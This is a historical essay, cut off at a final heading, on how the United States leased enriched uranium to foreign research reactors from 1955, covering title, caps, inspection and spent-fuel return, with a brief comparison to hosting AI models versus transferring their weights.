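# Retained Ownership and Return of Nuclear Fuel as Controls on Shared Technology, Compared with Hosted AI Services

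## Why the United States owned the fuel it shared

From 1955 the United States leased enriched uranium to research reactors in other countries. The foreign users paid for and ran the reactors, while the United States kept legal ownership of the fuel, capped the amount each country could hold and required the used fuel back. After 1964 it mostly sold the fuel instead, and the users' duty to return it and the American willingness to accept it weakened separately. The leases were an early attempt to let other countries use a dangerous technology without transferring it permanently. Companies and governments face a comparable choice with artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide whether foreign users may run a model remotely, receive a copy of it or buy the chips to run their own.

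### Uranium before and after the reactor

Natural uranium consists of about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235) and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. When a neutron strikes a U-235 atom, the atom can split, releasing heat and more neutrons, which go on to split other atoms. A reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate. Many reactor designs need a larger share of U-235 than natural uranium contains, so an enrichment plant raises the share to produce enriched uranium. The U.S. Code, in its title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 percent U-235. Uranium at or above that level can be used in a weapon, and uranium below it is low-enriched. The danger fresh fuel poses depends on its enrichment and on how much of it one holder can collect.

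Inside the reactor, the fuel's uranium-235 gradually splits into radioactive waste, while some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. After several years, the fuel no longer sustains a chain reaction efficiently and the operator removes it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. This spent fuel contains leftover uranium, plutonium and radioactive waste. As long as the three stay mixed, the intense radiation makes the plutonium hard to get at. Reprocessing removes that obstacle by chemically separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste.

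A country with no enrichment plant could thus obtain weapons material from fuel that was unsuitable for weapons when it arrived. President Gerald Ford had this danger in mind in October 1976, when he announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the "associated risks of proliferation", in the words that the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. American officials had seen the difficulty much earlier. The State Department and AEC (1957), in a joint progress report on nuclear cooperation, noted that the government had framed its aim solely as preventing diversion of the material it provided. They thought the material that foreign reactors would produce was by then an equal if not greater concern. (The AEC, or Atomic Energy Commission, was the agency that owned, leased and sold American nuclear fuel from 1947 to 1975.)

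### A monopoly that began at home

American ownership of fuel abroad grew out of a domestic law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC title to all "fissionable material" in the country, which meant mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Previous owners received compensation, and the AEC could let them keep possession of the material, but "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material".

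The AEC could still distribute what it owned, with or without charge, for research, medical therapy and licensed uses. Congress attached conditions similar to those in later foreign leases. No applicant could receive enough material to construct a weapon, and each had to disclose the intended use. The AEC had to recall the material if a holder broke the safety standards or the law, or used it in a way the application had not disclosed. Congress wrote these terms for American laboratories and hospitals, because the same Act barred the AEC from supplying any foreign government, or any person for use outside American jurisdiction. The Act also prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

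Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened the field to private companies and other countries but kept the ownership rule. A company could now own a reactor under licence, but not the fuel. Under Section 52, the government owned all "special nuclear material" within or under the jurisdiction of the United States, including any produced in the future. The term covered plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Plutonium that formed in a private company's reactor therefore belonged to the government from the start, and the AEC paid the company a "fair price" for producing it.

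Under section 53, an American user received fuel for the period of a licence. The United States kept title "at all times", and the user gained only the rights to the material that the licence defined. Commercial operators had to pay a charge for use and a further charge for the material their reactors consumed. The AEC could charge research and medical users or waive the charge, taking into account whether the user was a nonprofit institution. Although Congress called the document a licence, the arrangement worked like a fuel lease, in which the user pays to hold and use the fuel while the supplier keeps title. Pennsylvania State University, which the State Department and AEC listed among the operators of private research reactors in early 1957, ran its reactor on government-owned uranium.

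When the AEC began leasing fuel to foreign reactors, it extended a form of supply that American operators were already subject to. Congress ended compulsory government ownership by repealing section 52 in 1964, but the AEC could still lease fuel.

The domestic rule did not fully extend to other countries, however. Congress declared American title essential to security while the material was "within the United States", and section 52 applied only within American jurisdiction. Section 54, on foreign distribution, allowed the AEC to supply other nations under agreements with them but did not specify whether it should lease, sell or give them the material. The AEC could therefore keep ownership of material it sent abroad, but the law did not require it to.

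The means of enforcement also differed between domestic and foreign fuel. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could order the recapture of fuel it had distributed to domestic licensees, and could order entry into a plant to take it. It had no such power over fuel in foreign reactors, and had to rely on the foreign government's promises to get it back.

### From a world pool to bilateral agreements

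The United States first planned to share nuclear material abroad through an international pool. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the governments "principally involved" jointly contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency (the Nuclear Museum reproduces the passage). He wanted scientists around the world to have enough material to develop peaceful uses, and hoped that drawing down military stocks would also ease the arms race. The Soviet Union did not take up the disarmament part. Negotiators did not approve the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency until October 1956, and it still awaited ratification in early 1957. In the meantime, the United States went ahead with its own program, in which each recipient would deal directly with Washington. The Operations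 Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) called this an interim program of help for friendly countries.

Section 123 of the 1954 Act required an agreement for cooperation before any nuclear material could go to another country. The AEC submitted a proposed agreement to the president with its recommendation, and the president had to determine in writing that it would promote American security and would not pose an unreasonable risk to it. The agreement then had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session. Every agreement had to set out the scope and duration of the cooperation, and the other country had to give three guarantees. It would maintain the agreed safeguards, meaning the records, measurements and inspections that check whether material stays in peaceful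 use. It would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. It also would not pass the material to unauthorized persons or beyond its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed. Congress did not include American title or the return of spent fuel among these requirements, and both came instead from policy and contract.

The first proposed agreement was with Turkey. Eisenhower welcomed it on 3 May 1955 in his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955), and a White House release of the same day said that the AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of U-235, equivalent to 30 kilograms of uranium if the fuel were 20 percent enriched. The AEC was to draw the U-235 from a stock of only 100 kilograms that Eisenhower had approved for small research reactors and other research abroad. Under the plan that the Operations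 Coordinating Board drew up that January, the AEC would supply the enriched material, but a foreign government or group had to pay for making the fuel elements and for building the reactor, which could cost from $100,000 to several million dollars.

By February 1957, according to the State Department and AEC, the government had negotiated research-reactor agreements with 33 countries, twelve of which had ordered sixteen reactors from American manufacturers. The president had set aside 20,000 kilograms of U-235 for use abroad, two hundred times the stock that was to supply Turkey. Present policy, the agencies wrote, "provides for the lease of enriched fuel for use in research reactors abroad". The controls had been promised but not yet tried in practice. The agencies acknowledged that the United States had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country and had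 carried out no inspections under the agreements.

### The policy of 1955

The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defence officials, settled the general terms of sharing in early 1955. According to a memorandum of the 10 February discussion (National Security Council, 1955), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that giving up the program after more than a year of public promises would be "altogether disastrous" for foreign policy. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson, worried about security and cost, wanted to drop the idea of building nuclear power plants abroad for the time being. Eisenhower told the meeting to stress the positive side of the program and wanted to move as fast as possible with the Turks.

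The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) record an argument over how the United States should transfer nuclear material to foreign governments. Treasury and Budget officials wanted to require sale or lease except in "exceptionally compelling circumstances". The budget director feared that countries would otherwise line up for handouts, and Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, saw no reason why the United States should not get some return for its material. Eisenhower disliked the restriction and wanted to decide case by case. The policy paper that the Council adopted on 10 March, and then circulated as NSC 5507/2, favoured sale or lease but allowed another form of transfer where that better served American interests.

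The dispute was about money and diplomatic freedom. One side favored selling or leasing the material, and the other favored giving it away. In the minutes, nobody argues that a lease would control the material better than a sale.

The Council put its safeguards against diversion in other parts of the paper, which the State Department and AEC quoted in their progress report. The United States would supply limited amounts of material "not of weapons quality", which in practice meant uranium of no more than 20 percent U-235, except for gram quantities for research and limited amounts for reactors that test materials. The Council also directed negotiators to "ordinarily require" accounting and inspection, and chemical processing of used fuel "in U.S. facilities or under acceptable international arrangements".

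The place of processing mattered because whoever reprocesses spent fuel ends up holding the separated plutonium. If the fuel went back to an American plant, the foreign operator could use the reactor without ever possessing plutonium in a form ready for other purposes. But the word "ordinarily" allowed exceptions, and an acceptable international arrangement could put the work in a plant outside the United States. The requirement could apply whether a country had bought its uranium or leased it.

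### Title, custody and the duty to return

Under a foreign fuel lease, the United States kept title, or legal ownership, while the foreign holder had custody, or physical possession. The holder also had a duty to return the fuel, usually once the reactor had finished with it. Ownership alone may therefore not explain everything the lease achieved.

As owner, the United States could object if the holder tried to sell the fuel or put it to another use, and it could demand the fuel back on the terms of the lease. But it could not physically stop a foreign government from misusing the fuel, because the leases placed the fuel in foreign custody from the day of delivery. Section 52 settled who owned the plutonium that formed in fuel held by American operators, but outside American jurisdiction the parties had to settle this by contract.

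A duty to return spent fuel limits how long the fuel, and the plutonium in it, can build up in the holder's hands, if the holder complies. It also requires a supplier that is willing to take the fuel and has somewhere to put it. The AEC announced the basis of its processing contracts with private reactor operators only on 7 March 1957, two years after the Council had adopted the policy, and applied the same approach to processing costs for foreign and domestic operators. Take-back, the supplier's acceptance of spent fuel it once supplied, can therefore fail even when the holder is ready to ship. It can also continue after the supplier has sold the fuel and no longer owns it.

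The same distinctions apply to AI, although the thing shared is a file or a service. A model's weights are a file of learned numbers that, with suitable software and chips, is enough to run the model. A developer can transfer the weights to a foreign user, or it can offer a hosted service, in which the model runs on computers the provider controls and the user only sends requests and receives outputs. Unlike a lessee of reactor fuel, who had custody of the material, the user of a hosted model never has custody of the weights. The first question for the comparison is how much of the control the United States sought over its fuel came from owning it, how much from possessing it and how much from getting it back. The second is which of these an AI supplier keeps when it hosts a model, hands over the weights or exports the chips.

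## What the fuel leases said

A country that wanted American reactor fuel signed an agreement for cooperation and a lease contract. The agreement set general limits on how much uranium the country could hold, what it could use the uranium for and what the Americans could inspect. The lease covered a particular supply of fuel, including its delivery, charges, return date and risk of loss. It was normally subject to the agreement and ended when the agreement did.

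### The agreement with Israel

Israel and the United States signed an agreement on research reactors on 12 July 1955. The United Nations published the text as *Agreement for Co-operation concerning Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), and it follows the standard form of that year. The AEC agreed to lease enriched uranium to the Israeli government. The AEC could sell Israel other reactor materials, but the agreement made no provision for selling enriched uranium. The Israeli government was the lessee even if a private organization ran the reactor. In that case, the government had to keep enough control over the fuel and the reactor to carry out its promises, so the United States always had a government to hold responsible.

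Israel could have at most six kilograms of leased U-235 in its custody at any time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. Because the limit applied to the stock in the country rather than the total supplied over the years, the AEC could keep a reactor running indefinitely, provided that Israel returned used fuel as new fuel arrived.

The actual ceiling was somewhat higher than six kilograms, because the agreement let the AEC supply extra fuel to keep the reactor running while old fuel elements cooled in Israel or were on their way back. Fuel that has just left a reactor is intensely radioactive and has to cool before it can be shipped. The AEC alone judged how much extra fuel was necessary.

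Israel had to maintain its own safeguards to ensure that the uranium was used only for the agreed purpose. It also had to record the reactor's power levels and how much fuel it burned, and report both to the AEC every year. The AEC could use these figures to estimate how much U-235 the reactor should have used up and compare the estimate with the fuel Israel returned. If the AEC asked, Israel had to let AEC representatives observe the condition and use of the leased material and the performance of the reactor. This right covered only the leased material and the reactor that used it, so it would not have applied to a reactor that Israel built without American help and ran on other fuel.

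The agreement also contained the 1954 Act's guarantees against military use and unauthorized transfer. The AEC could approve a transfer to another country only if that country had its own agreement with the United States. The guarantees covered anything transferred "by lease, sale, or otherwise", so Israel's promise of peaceful use would have been just as binding if it had bought the uranium.

The agreement was to run for five years, after which Israel had to deliver all the leased fuel to a site in the United States at its own expense. It had no clause on title, so American ownership followed simply from the AEC leasing the uranium. It also set out no penalty or procedure in case Israel broke its terms.

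### Where the limits came from

The National Security Council recommended in 1954 that uranium for small foreign reactors not be of weapons quality, but the government had no official definition of the term. Hafstad, the AEC's director of reactor development, proposed one in a secret staff paper, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954).

He divided the uranium into two bands by enrichment. Uranium enriched to 10 percent or less would not count as weapons quality in any amount, because Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had advised that it was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent would be acceptable only if the AEC limited the total that any one country held. On this reasoning, a 20 percent enrichment limit also needed a limit on quantity, and the agreement with Israel had both.

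The AEC could have avoided the second limit by supplying no uranium enriched above 10 percent, but that would have made the reactors considerably worse or more expensive. American research reactors commonly used uranium enriched to 93 percent. Researchers use the neutrons from these reactors to make radioactive isotopes, treat patients and study materials. Less enriched fuel contains more U-238, which absorbs some of the neutrons, so the designer has to add U-235 to compensate.

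Hafstad's preliminary estimate was that a reactor using fuel enriched to 20 percent needed only about 20 to 25 percent more U-235 than one using 93 percent fuel, and a similar increase in power to deliver the same flow of neutrons. One pool-type reactor in the paper would have needed 3.0 kilograms instead of 2.4. These increases added relatively little to the cost of construction or operation. At 10 percent enrichment, however, a reactor might need two or three times as much U-235, and raising its power by the same factor would have been expensive. Twenty percent was about as low as the AEC could go without a substantial loss of performance.

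The change still required new fuel elements. For the same amount of U-235, fuel at 20 percent contains several times as much total uranium, and with the existing alloys the elements would have been five to ten times as bulky. Designers could avoid this by packing the uranium more densely. Cast alloys of uranium and aluminum had not worked well at high concentrations, but a heat-bonded mixture of uranium oxide and aluminum had done well in limited tests. Hafstad acknowledged that no reactor in the United States yet ran on fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

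Lower enrichment also had a drawback for weapons control. Fuel at 20 percent contains far more U-238, the source of the plutonium in spent fuel. A table in the Atomic Energy Commission paper compared the two fuels in a large materials-testing reactor. The reactor would produce less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day with 93 percent fuel and about 0.6 grams with 20 percent fuel. These quantities were small, and most of the proposed reactors were much less powerful. But the enrichment limit made the fresh fuel less dangerous while increasing the plutonium in the spent fuel, so the duty to return spent fuel became more important.

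Hafstad expected foreign countries to buy their reactors from commercial companies and the AEC to supply the uranium "on a loan basis". He listed the loan among his assumptions and did not present it as a safeguard. He argued that the program was safe because of the limits on enrichment and quantity, which the AEC could also have imposed on uranium it sold.

### The limit on enrichment loosens

The 20 percent limit did not last long. In April 1958 the AEC announced that it would consider supplying friendly countries with more highly enriched fuel, up to 8 kilograms of U-235 in the core of a research reactor. In return, the country's agreement for cooperation had to contain comprehensive safeguards against diversion to military use.

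The Netherlands was among the countries that benefited. On 17 March 1960 it leased about 5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to about 90 percent, for a small research reactor at Petten. The *Tractatenblad*, the Dutch treaty gazette, printed the lease in *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1965). Under the lease's schedule, the Netherlands was to receive the uranium around June 1960 and return about 4 kilograms two years later, still highly enriched at about 85 percent.

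Elsewhere the AEC relaxed the limit on enrichment but kept the limit on quantity. In 1966 the Philippines asked for fuel enriched to 93 percent to replace the fuel in its research reactor. Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, explained the request to Congress in a hearing that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published in *International Agreements for Cooperation 1966* (1966). The AEC had previously amended such agreements to allow 90 percent enrichment, but 93 percent had become its standard product for research reactors. Seaborg said the new fuel would be more economical, produce neutrons more efficiently and widen the range of experiments. When the committee's chairman asked how much material was involved, Seaborg said the ceiling was still 6 kilograms.

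The amended agreement kept the limit of 6 kilograms of U-235 but not the 20 percent limit on enrichment. Hafstad had considered a quantity limit sufficient only for uranium enriched to 20 percent or less. At 20 percent enrichment, 6 kilograms of U-235 is contained in 30 kilograms of uranium, but at 93 percent it is contained in about 6.5 kilograms.

The AEC relied on inspection to compensate. Because the Philippines could now receive highly enriched uranium, the amendment added the standard comprehensive American safeguards. These would remain suspended as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the reactor and would resume if the IAEA stopped inspecting. Seaborg told the committee that the IAEA had made two inspections since 1965 and found everything satisfactory.

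### What a lease cost

Japan signed its first lease, the *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1956), on 23 November 1956 for a reactor at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute in Tokai-mura. The database "The World and Japan" reproduces the text. The AEC leased Japan about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 19.5 and 20 percent, containing 2 kilograms of U-235. A contractor working for Japan turned the uranium into reactor fuel in the United States, and the Japanese government took delivery at an American port.

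Japan paid two charges. The first was a use charge of 4 percent a year on the value of the uranium, which worked like interest on a loan. The lease based that value on the AEC's price list at the time of delivery. The AEC had originally asked $25 a gram for U-235 in 20 percent fuel and had since lowered the price to about $16. Eisenhower later gave a similar figure in his *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available* (1957), which valued 100,000 kilograms of U-235 at about $1.7 billion, or $17 a gram, at prices the AEC had set in November 1956.

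At $16 a gram, Japan's 2 kilograms would have been worth about $32,000, and the use charge would have been about $1,280 a year. At the original $25 a gram, the fuel would have been worth $50,000 and the charge would have been $2,000 a year. Japan's actual bill depended on the AEC's list price on the day of delivery.

The second charge was for the uranium the reactor used up. When the fuel came back, an analyst chosen by both governments would measure how much uranium remained and how enriched it was. Japan would then pay the difference in value between the uranium delivered and the uranium returned. For example, if fuel worth $32,000 on delivery was worth $30,000 on return, Japan would owe $2,000. The lease applied the same price list to both values, so a change in the AEC's prices while the fuel was in Japan would not affect this charge.

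These sums were small compared with the cost of a research reactor. Leasing meant that a government did not have to buy the fuel, and the annual charge gave it some reason to return fuel it was not using. But $1,280 a year would hardly have deterred a government that wanted to keep the uranium for other reasons.

A second, more elaborate Dutch lease, signed on 28 December 1960, set up an account that worked much like a bank loan. The AEC added the value of fuel it delivered and subtracted the value of fuel the Netherlands returned or paid for. It calculated the use charge from the daily balance. The AEC could change its rates and prices on thirty days' notice, effective the following January or July.

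The return date could also change. Japan's second lease, signed in May 1957, required it to return the fuel by 30 September 1960. Five weeks before that date, Japan asked to keep the fuel longer. The AEC agreed the same day, and an exchange of letters was enough to extend the deadline by eight years, to 30 September 1968.

### Title, audits and blending

Neither Japan's first lease nor the Dutch lease of March 1960 had a clause on title. In December 1960 a new Dutch lease replaced the March one and took over its fuel. Under the text in the Tractatenblad, title to all the material would remain with the United States government at all times. The Netherlands had to keep the new fuel at Petten unless both sides agreed in writing on another place, and it could not blend any leased material without the AEC's consent. Either side could cancel the lease if the other failed to meet its obligations.

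By 1970 the AEC was using a still more detailed contract. Japan signed one, the *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1970), on 25 September. Under it, the US government again kept title "at all times", but now "except as otherwise provided" in the lease or agreed in writing. Japan could hold the material only until the end of December unless the two sides extended that period, because the AEC was deciding whether to continue leasing.

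The 1970 lease gave the AEC much closer oversight than the annual reports of 1955. Japan had to keep complete records of where the material was, how it moved and how much remained. It had to take a physical inventory at least once a year, counting material it had passed to others. It also had to report twice a year on what it had consumed. The AEC could visit at all reasonable times, audit the reports and take samples for analysis, using procedures both sides accepted. It needed Japan's consent only for tests that would destroy a finished fuel element or other article.

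The AEC could suspend or terminate the lease if Japan failed to meet its obligations and did not correct the failure within thirty days of written notice. It could not suspend or terminate the lease over a failure that was beyond Japan's control and not its fault. Termination brought forward the date on which Japan had to return everything it held.

The exceptions to American title mattered most when Japan blended uranium. A fuel manufacturer may mix batches from different owners to reach a particular enrichment. Nobody can then tell which atoms belonged to which owner, so the contract had to settle who owned what.

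For ordinary enriched uranium, ownership of the blend depended on whether the parties to the blending sent the AEC a written agreement within 120 days. If they did, the United States took title to a share of the mixture. For example, if Japan blended leased uranium worth $30,000 with more highly enriched uranium of its own, the United States would own a part of the mixture worth up to $30,000, and Japan would pay for any shortfall. If the other uranium was less enriched, the lease measured the American share by the natural uranium needed to make it, and Japan again paid for any loss in value. If the parties sent no agreement in time, the lease treated Japan as having bought the leased uranium in the blend, and Japan took title when it paid.

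The AEC controlled plutonium and uranium-233 more tightly. At delivery, it could forbid Japan to blend them. If it did not, and Japan wanted to mix leased plutonium with other plutonium, Japan had to either obtain terms in advance or accept whatever the AEC decided afterwards.

These rules gave the AEC less control than earlier leases had. In 1966, the AEC had told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a country could not blend leased material without prior consent. A country that had bought its uranium could blend it and only had to inform the AEC for safeguards purposes. The right to refuse blending was therefore one of the few things a lease added to the terms of a sale. Under the 1970 lease, Japan could blend ordinary enriched uranium first and settle its ownership later, if necessary by buying it.

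### Leases through the IAEA

The United States also leased fuel through the IAEA. The AEC leased the fuel to the IAEA, which leased it to the country with the reactor. One such contract, with Uruguay, is dated 24 September 1965 and appears in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1967). It covered about 16 kilograms of uranium containing 3.2 kilograms of U-235, just under 20 percent, for a small training and research reactor.

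The fuel was already in storage in Montevideo, in American custody, and the AEC handed it directly to Uruguay. But Uruguay paid the IAEA, which paid the AEC, and liability followed the same chain, with Uruguay answering to the IAEA for any loss and the IAEA answering to the AEC. At the then-current charge of $2.23 per gram of uranium, the fuel was worth about $35,800. The use charge had risen to 4.75 percent a year, or about $1,700 a year.

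Title stayed with the United States, but Uruguay could buy any of the fuel at any time by paying its value. Title would then pass to the IAEA and immediately on to Uruguay. The AEC could also give some of the fuel away under its offer to the IAEA of up to $50,000 worth of free material each year for research and medicine. The United States evidently did not regard its ownership of this fuel as essential to security, since Uruguay could buy all of it for less than $36,000.

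The lease required Uruguay to return the fuel and barred it from using the fuel outside the reactor or sending it abroad unless the parties agreed otherwise. Buying the fuel would have ended these obligations. A separate agreement between Uruguay and the IAEA, signed the same day, applied regardless of who owned the fuel. In it, Uruguay promised not to use the reactor or its fuel for any military purpose and accepted IAEA inspections and IAEA rules on transfers abroad.

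The Uruguayan contract also provided for an independent laboratory to settle disagreements over the quantity or composition of the fuel. For other disputes, any party could demand arbitration, and if one side refused to choose its own arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice would appoint one. The tribunal's decision was binding. Japan's leases of 1956 and 1970 had no such provision for general disputes, though the 1970 lease provided for an umpire to resolve differences over measurements.

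### Payment for lost or stolen fuel

All these leases made the holder pay for missing fuel. Japan's first lease made Japan responsible for any loss or destruction "however caused", and the AEC agreed to lease it replacements for significant accidental losses. The Dutch lease of March 1960 was the most direct. If the AEC determined that the Netherlands could not return a fuel element because of "loss, theft, or total destruction", the Netherlands had sixty days to pay the value of the uranium in it. The use charge then stopped.

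This was the remedy for uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The Uruguayan contract included a small amount of similar uranium, in measuring instruments, at $10.81 a gram. At that price, losing all 5 kilograms at Petten would have cost the Netherlands about $54,000. The AEC's price in 1960 may have been different, but the payment would still have compensated the United States only for the uranium's commercial value, regardless of who might have it or what they could do with it.

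The December lease applied the same rule to any loss, whether or not the Netherlands was at fault. This gave the Netherlands a reason to look after the fuel and spared the AEC from having to prove negligence. But it also treated theft the same as an accident or the ordinary burning of uranium in the reactor.

The 1970 lease went further by defining consumption to include both loss and "material unaccounted for". Title to consumed material passed to Japan once it had made the final payment, except where the material had only lost value because its enrichment had changed. The United States would therefore be paid for uranium that disappeared, but would no longer own it. If the uranium was later found, the AEC could put it back on Japan's account and refund the payment.

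Title was therefore a weak control on the most serious risk, that a government would secretly keep some of the uranium. It gave the United States a legal claim, but the contract allowed the holder to satisfy that claim with money, so a government could report the uranium as lost and pay for it. This would break its promise of peaceful use, which applied whoever owned the uranium, but the AEC would have to discover the deception through audits and inspections. The limit on quantity would also restrict how much a country could keep in this way.

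An owner can ordinarily ask a court to order the return of its property, but that was difficult when the holder was a foreign government. American federal law governed the interpretation of the Dutch lease of March 1960 and Japan's lease of 1970. But in letters exchanged with Japan's 1956 and 1970 leases, Japan and the AEC agreed that certain provisions did not subject the Japanese government to American courts without its consent. In 1970, those provisions included the clause on governing law.

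## The return of spent fuel and the plutonium in it

A spent fuel element from a research reactor still held much of its original uranium, along with a little new plutonium. The leases required the holder to send it back and specified how. The holder paid for most of the journey. The United States got back uranium it owned, and the plutonium left the holder's country before anyone there could separate it.

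### From the reactor to the reprocessing plant

The Dutch lease of March 1960, printed in the Tractatenblad, describes the return route for used fuel. The Netherlands first had to let the fuel elements cool, which kept them in Dutch hands for some time after use.

American agreements forbade the holder to tamper with the fuel during this interval. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959) reproduces one such clause, from a 1958 agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), an organization of six Western European countries. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, nobody could alter the "form and content" of a fuel element between its removal from the reactor and its delivery to the AEC or another plant. Reprocessing begins with cutting up the fuel and dissolving it in acid, so the clause ruled out even the first steps towards separating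 plutonium. It also kept the user's chemists from practising on real spent fuel, and it kept the elements intact, so a visitor could count them.

Under the Dutch lease, the Netherlands then shipped the fuel at its own expense to an American port, and normally on to a plant, both chosen by the AEC. The expense gave the Netherlands a reason to delay the shipment, but delay also cost money because the annual use charge continued until the AEC accepted the fuel. At the prices the AEC set in November 1956, the 5 kilograms of uranium for Petten, enriched to about 90 percent, would have been worth about $77,000, and the charge would have been about $3,100 a year. The lease also set an approximate return date, which the two sides could change by letter, so the AEC would know when a shipment was late.

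After delivery, the AEC, or a Dutch contractor whose results needed the AEC's agreement, determined how much uranium remained and how enriched it was. If more uranium was missing than the reactor's records showed it had burned, the AEC would have grounds to suspect a diversion. But the uranium and plutonium inside an intact spent element are hard to measure precisely, and an accurate figure usually has to wait until a plant has dissolved the fuel. The AEC could therefore count elements at Petten, but it needed the fuel back to check their contents fully.

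The AEC could reprocess the fuel itself and bill the Netherlands. It could also name another plant, and the Netherlands then had to arrange and pay for the work to the AEC's specifications. Either way, the AEC decided where the plutonium was separated, and so who would hold it at that point and who would learn how to extract it.

The Netherlands received credit for the uranium and plutonium recovered. At 1956 prices, the uranium due back, about 4 kilograms, would have been worth about $58,000. The Netherlands would then have had to pay about $19,000 for the uranium used up, plus the cost of reprocessing and minus the value of any plutonium. If it had kept the fuel, it would have lost the $58,000 credit.

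Some fuel would cost more to reprocess than its contents were worth. The AEC gave no credit for such fuel but promised to take it anyway, for storage or other disposal, so the return of the fuel did not depend on its value. This was a considerable benefit to a small country with nowhere to put radioactive waste.

The lease that replaced this one in December 1960 was less favorable to the Netherlands, which now had to return the uranium as purified uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, after processing in a plant acceptable to the AEC. If only the AEC's own plants were available, the AEC could choose to accept the fuel in another form and charge for processing it, while the use charge continued. If the AEC declined, the Netherlands had to pay the full value of any material it returned in the wrong form, plus a fee for handling, storage and disposal. In a little over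 nine months, the AEC had moved much of the financial risk of spent fuel onto the user while keeping its say over where the fuel was processed.

### Why the cap depended on return

The cap on a country's leased uranium could not have worked for long unless the country returned its used fuel. Suppose a reactor needed a load of 3 kilograms of U-235 every two years. If the country kept the used fuel, it would reach a 6-kilogram cap with the second or third load, depending on how much U-235 the reactor had burned. The AEC would then have to stop supplying fuel or keep raising the cap. After ten years, the country would still have much of the 15 kilograms it had received.

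The cap also covered only U-235, not the plutonium that built up in the fuel as the U-235 burned. Removing the spent fuel took away both materials.

Even if it returned spent fuel promptly, a country could have considerably more than the stated amount. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's semiannual report to Congress (AEC, 1957), the usual 6 kilograms, which the AEC could raise to 12 by amending an agreement, covered only material in use in the country's reactors at any one time. Fuel that was cooling or in transit did not count toward this amount.

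In February 1957, the State Department and AEC estimated for planning purposes that these "pipe-line" provisions tripled the amounts stated in the agreements. A factor of three would fit a reactor with one fuel load in use, one cooling, and one in transit to or from the United States. On this estimate, an agreement for 6 kilograms of U-235 could require 18 kilograms, the amount in 90 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent.

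The two agencies put the program's total commitments at about 11,200 kilograms of U-235, of which 5,000 kilograms was a conditional pledge to the future IAEA. Given the tripling, the remaining 6,200 kilograms or so implies that the agreements themselves stated only about 2,100 kilograms. A further 4,000 kilograms would remain in the United States while manufacturers turned it into fuel.

These were estimates of how much uranium the AEC might have to set aside, and actual shipments were far smaller. By the end of June 1959 the United States had distributed only 286 kilograms of U-235 abroad, according to a progress report that James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated with the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. But the multiplier shows how much the cap depended on the speed of return. If fuel took longer to cool or ship, the AEC had to let more build up abroad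 or let a reactor stand idle.

### Plutonium from research and power reactors

Research reactors made little plutonium. Hafstad's figure for a large materials-testing reactor on 20 percent fuel was 0.6 grams a day, or about 220 grams a year if the reactor ran every day. On 93 percent fuel, the same reactor would make less than 8 grams a year. Even on 20 percent fuel, it would need about 27 years to make the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Most of the reactors that the United States exported were much smaller.

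A power reactor makes far more plutonium, because it runs at high power for long periods on fuel that is mostly U-238. The planned Euratom program was to consist of power plants with a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, and Congress authorized the AEC to buy up to 4,100 kilograms of their plutonium, generally over ten years of operation. That limit averages about 410 kilograms a year, nearly 1,900 times as much as Hafstad's testing reactor would make. It applied only to American purchases, so the plants could have produced more or less.

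The duty to return fuel therefore served different purposes for the two kinds of reactor. From research reactors, the United States mainly got back enriched uranium, which was the greater danger once the AEC began supplying fuel enriched to 90 percent. For power reactors, the main concern was plutonium, since their fuel produced a great deal of it while research fuel produced little. Yet under the terms of November 1956, the AEC generally kept title to research fuel by leasing it and gave up title to power fuel by selling it.

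Early power agreements partly made up for this by controlling where reprocessing took place. Those with Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands required it to be done in the United States or at a plant the United States designated. The requirement followed the National Security Council's 1955 instruction and applied to fuel the customer had bought, so a buyer could own the plutonium in its fuel but have no right to extract it at home.

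In their 1957 report, the State Department and AEC described the material that foreign reactors would produce as an "equally if not more important element" of the control problem. Limiting the enrichment and quantity of the fuel supplied could not solve this part of the problem.

The same report mentioned that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend too closely on the United States, and that several countries seemed to be planning their own or "uncontrolled" sources of nuclear material. A reactor that ran on a country's own natural uranium would also produce plutonium, but its owner would have no American lease or supply contract requiring it to send the spent fuel anywhere.

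### The offer to buy plutonium

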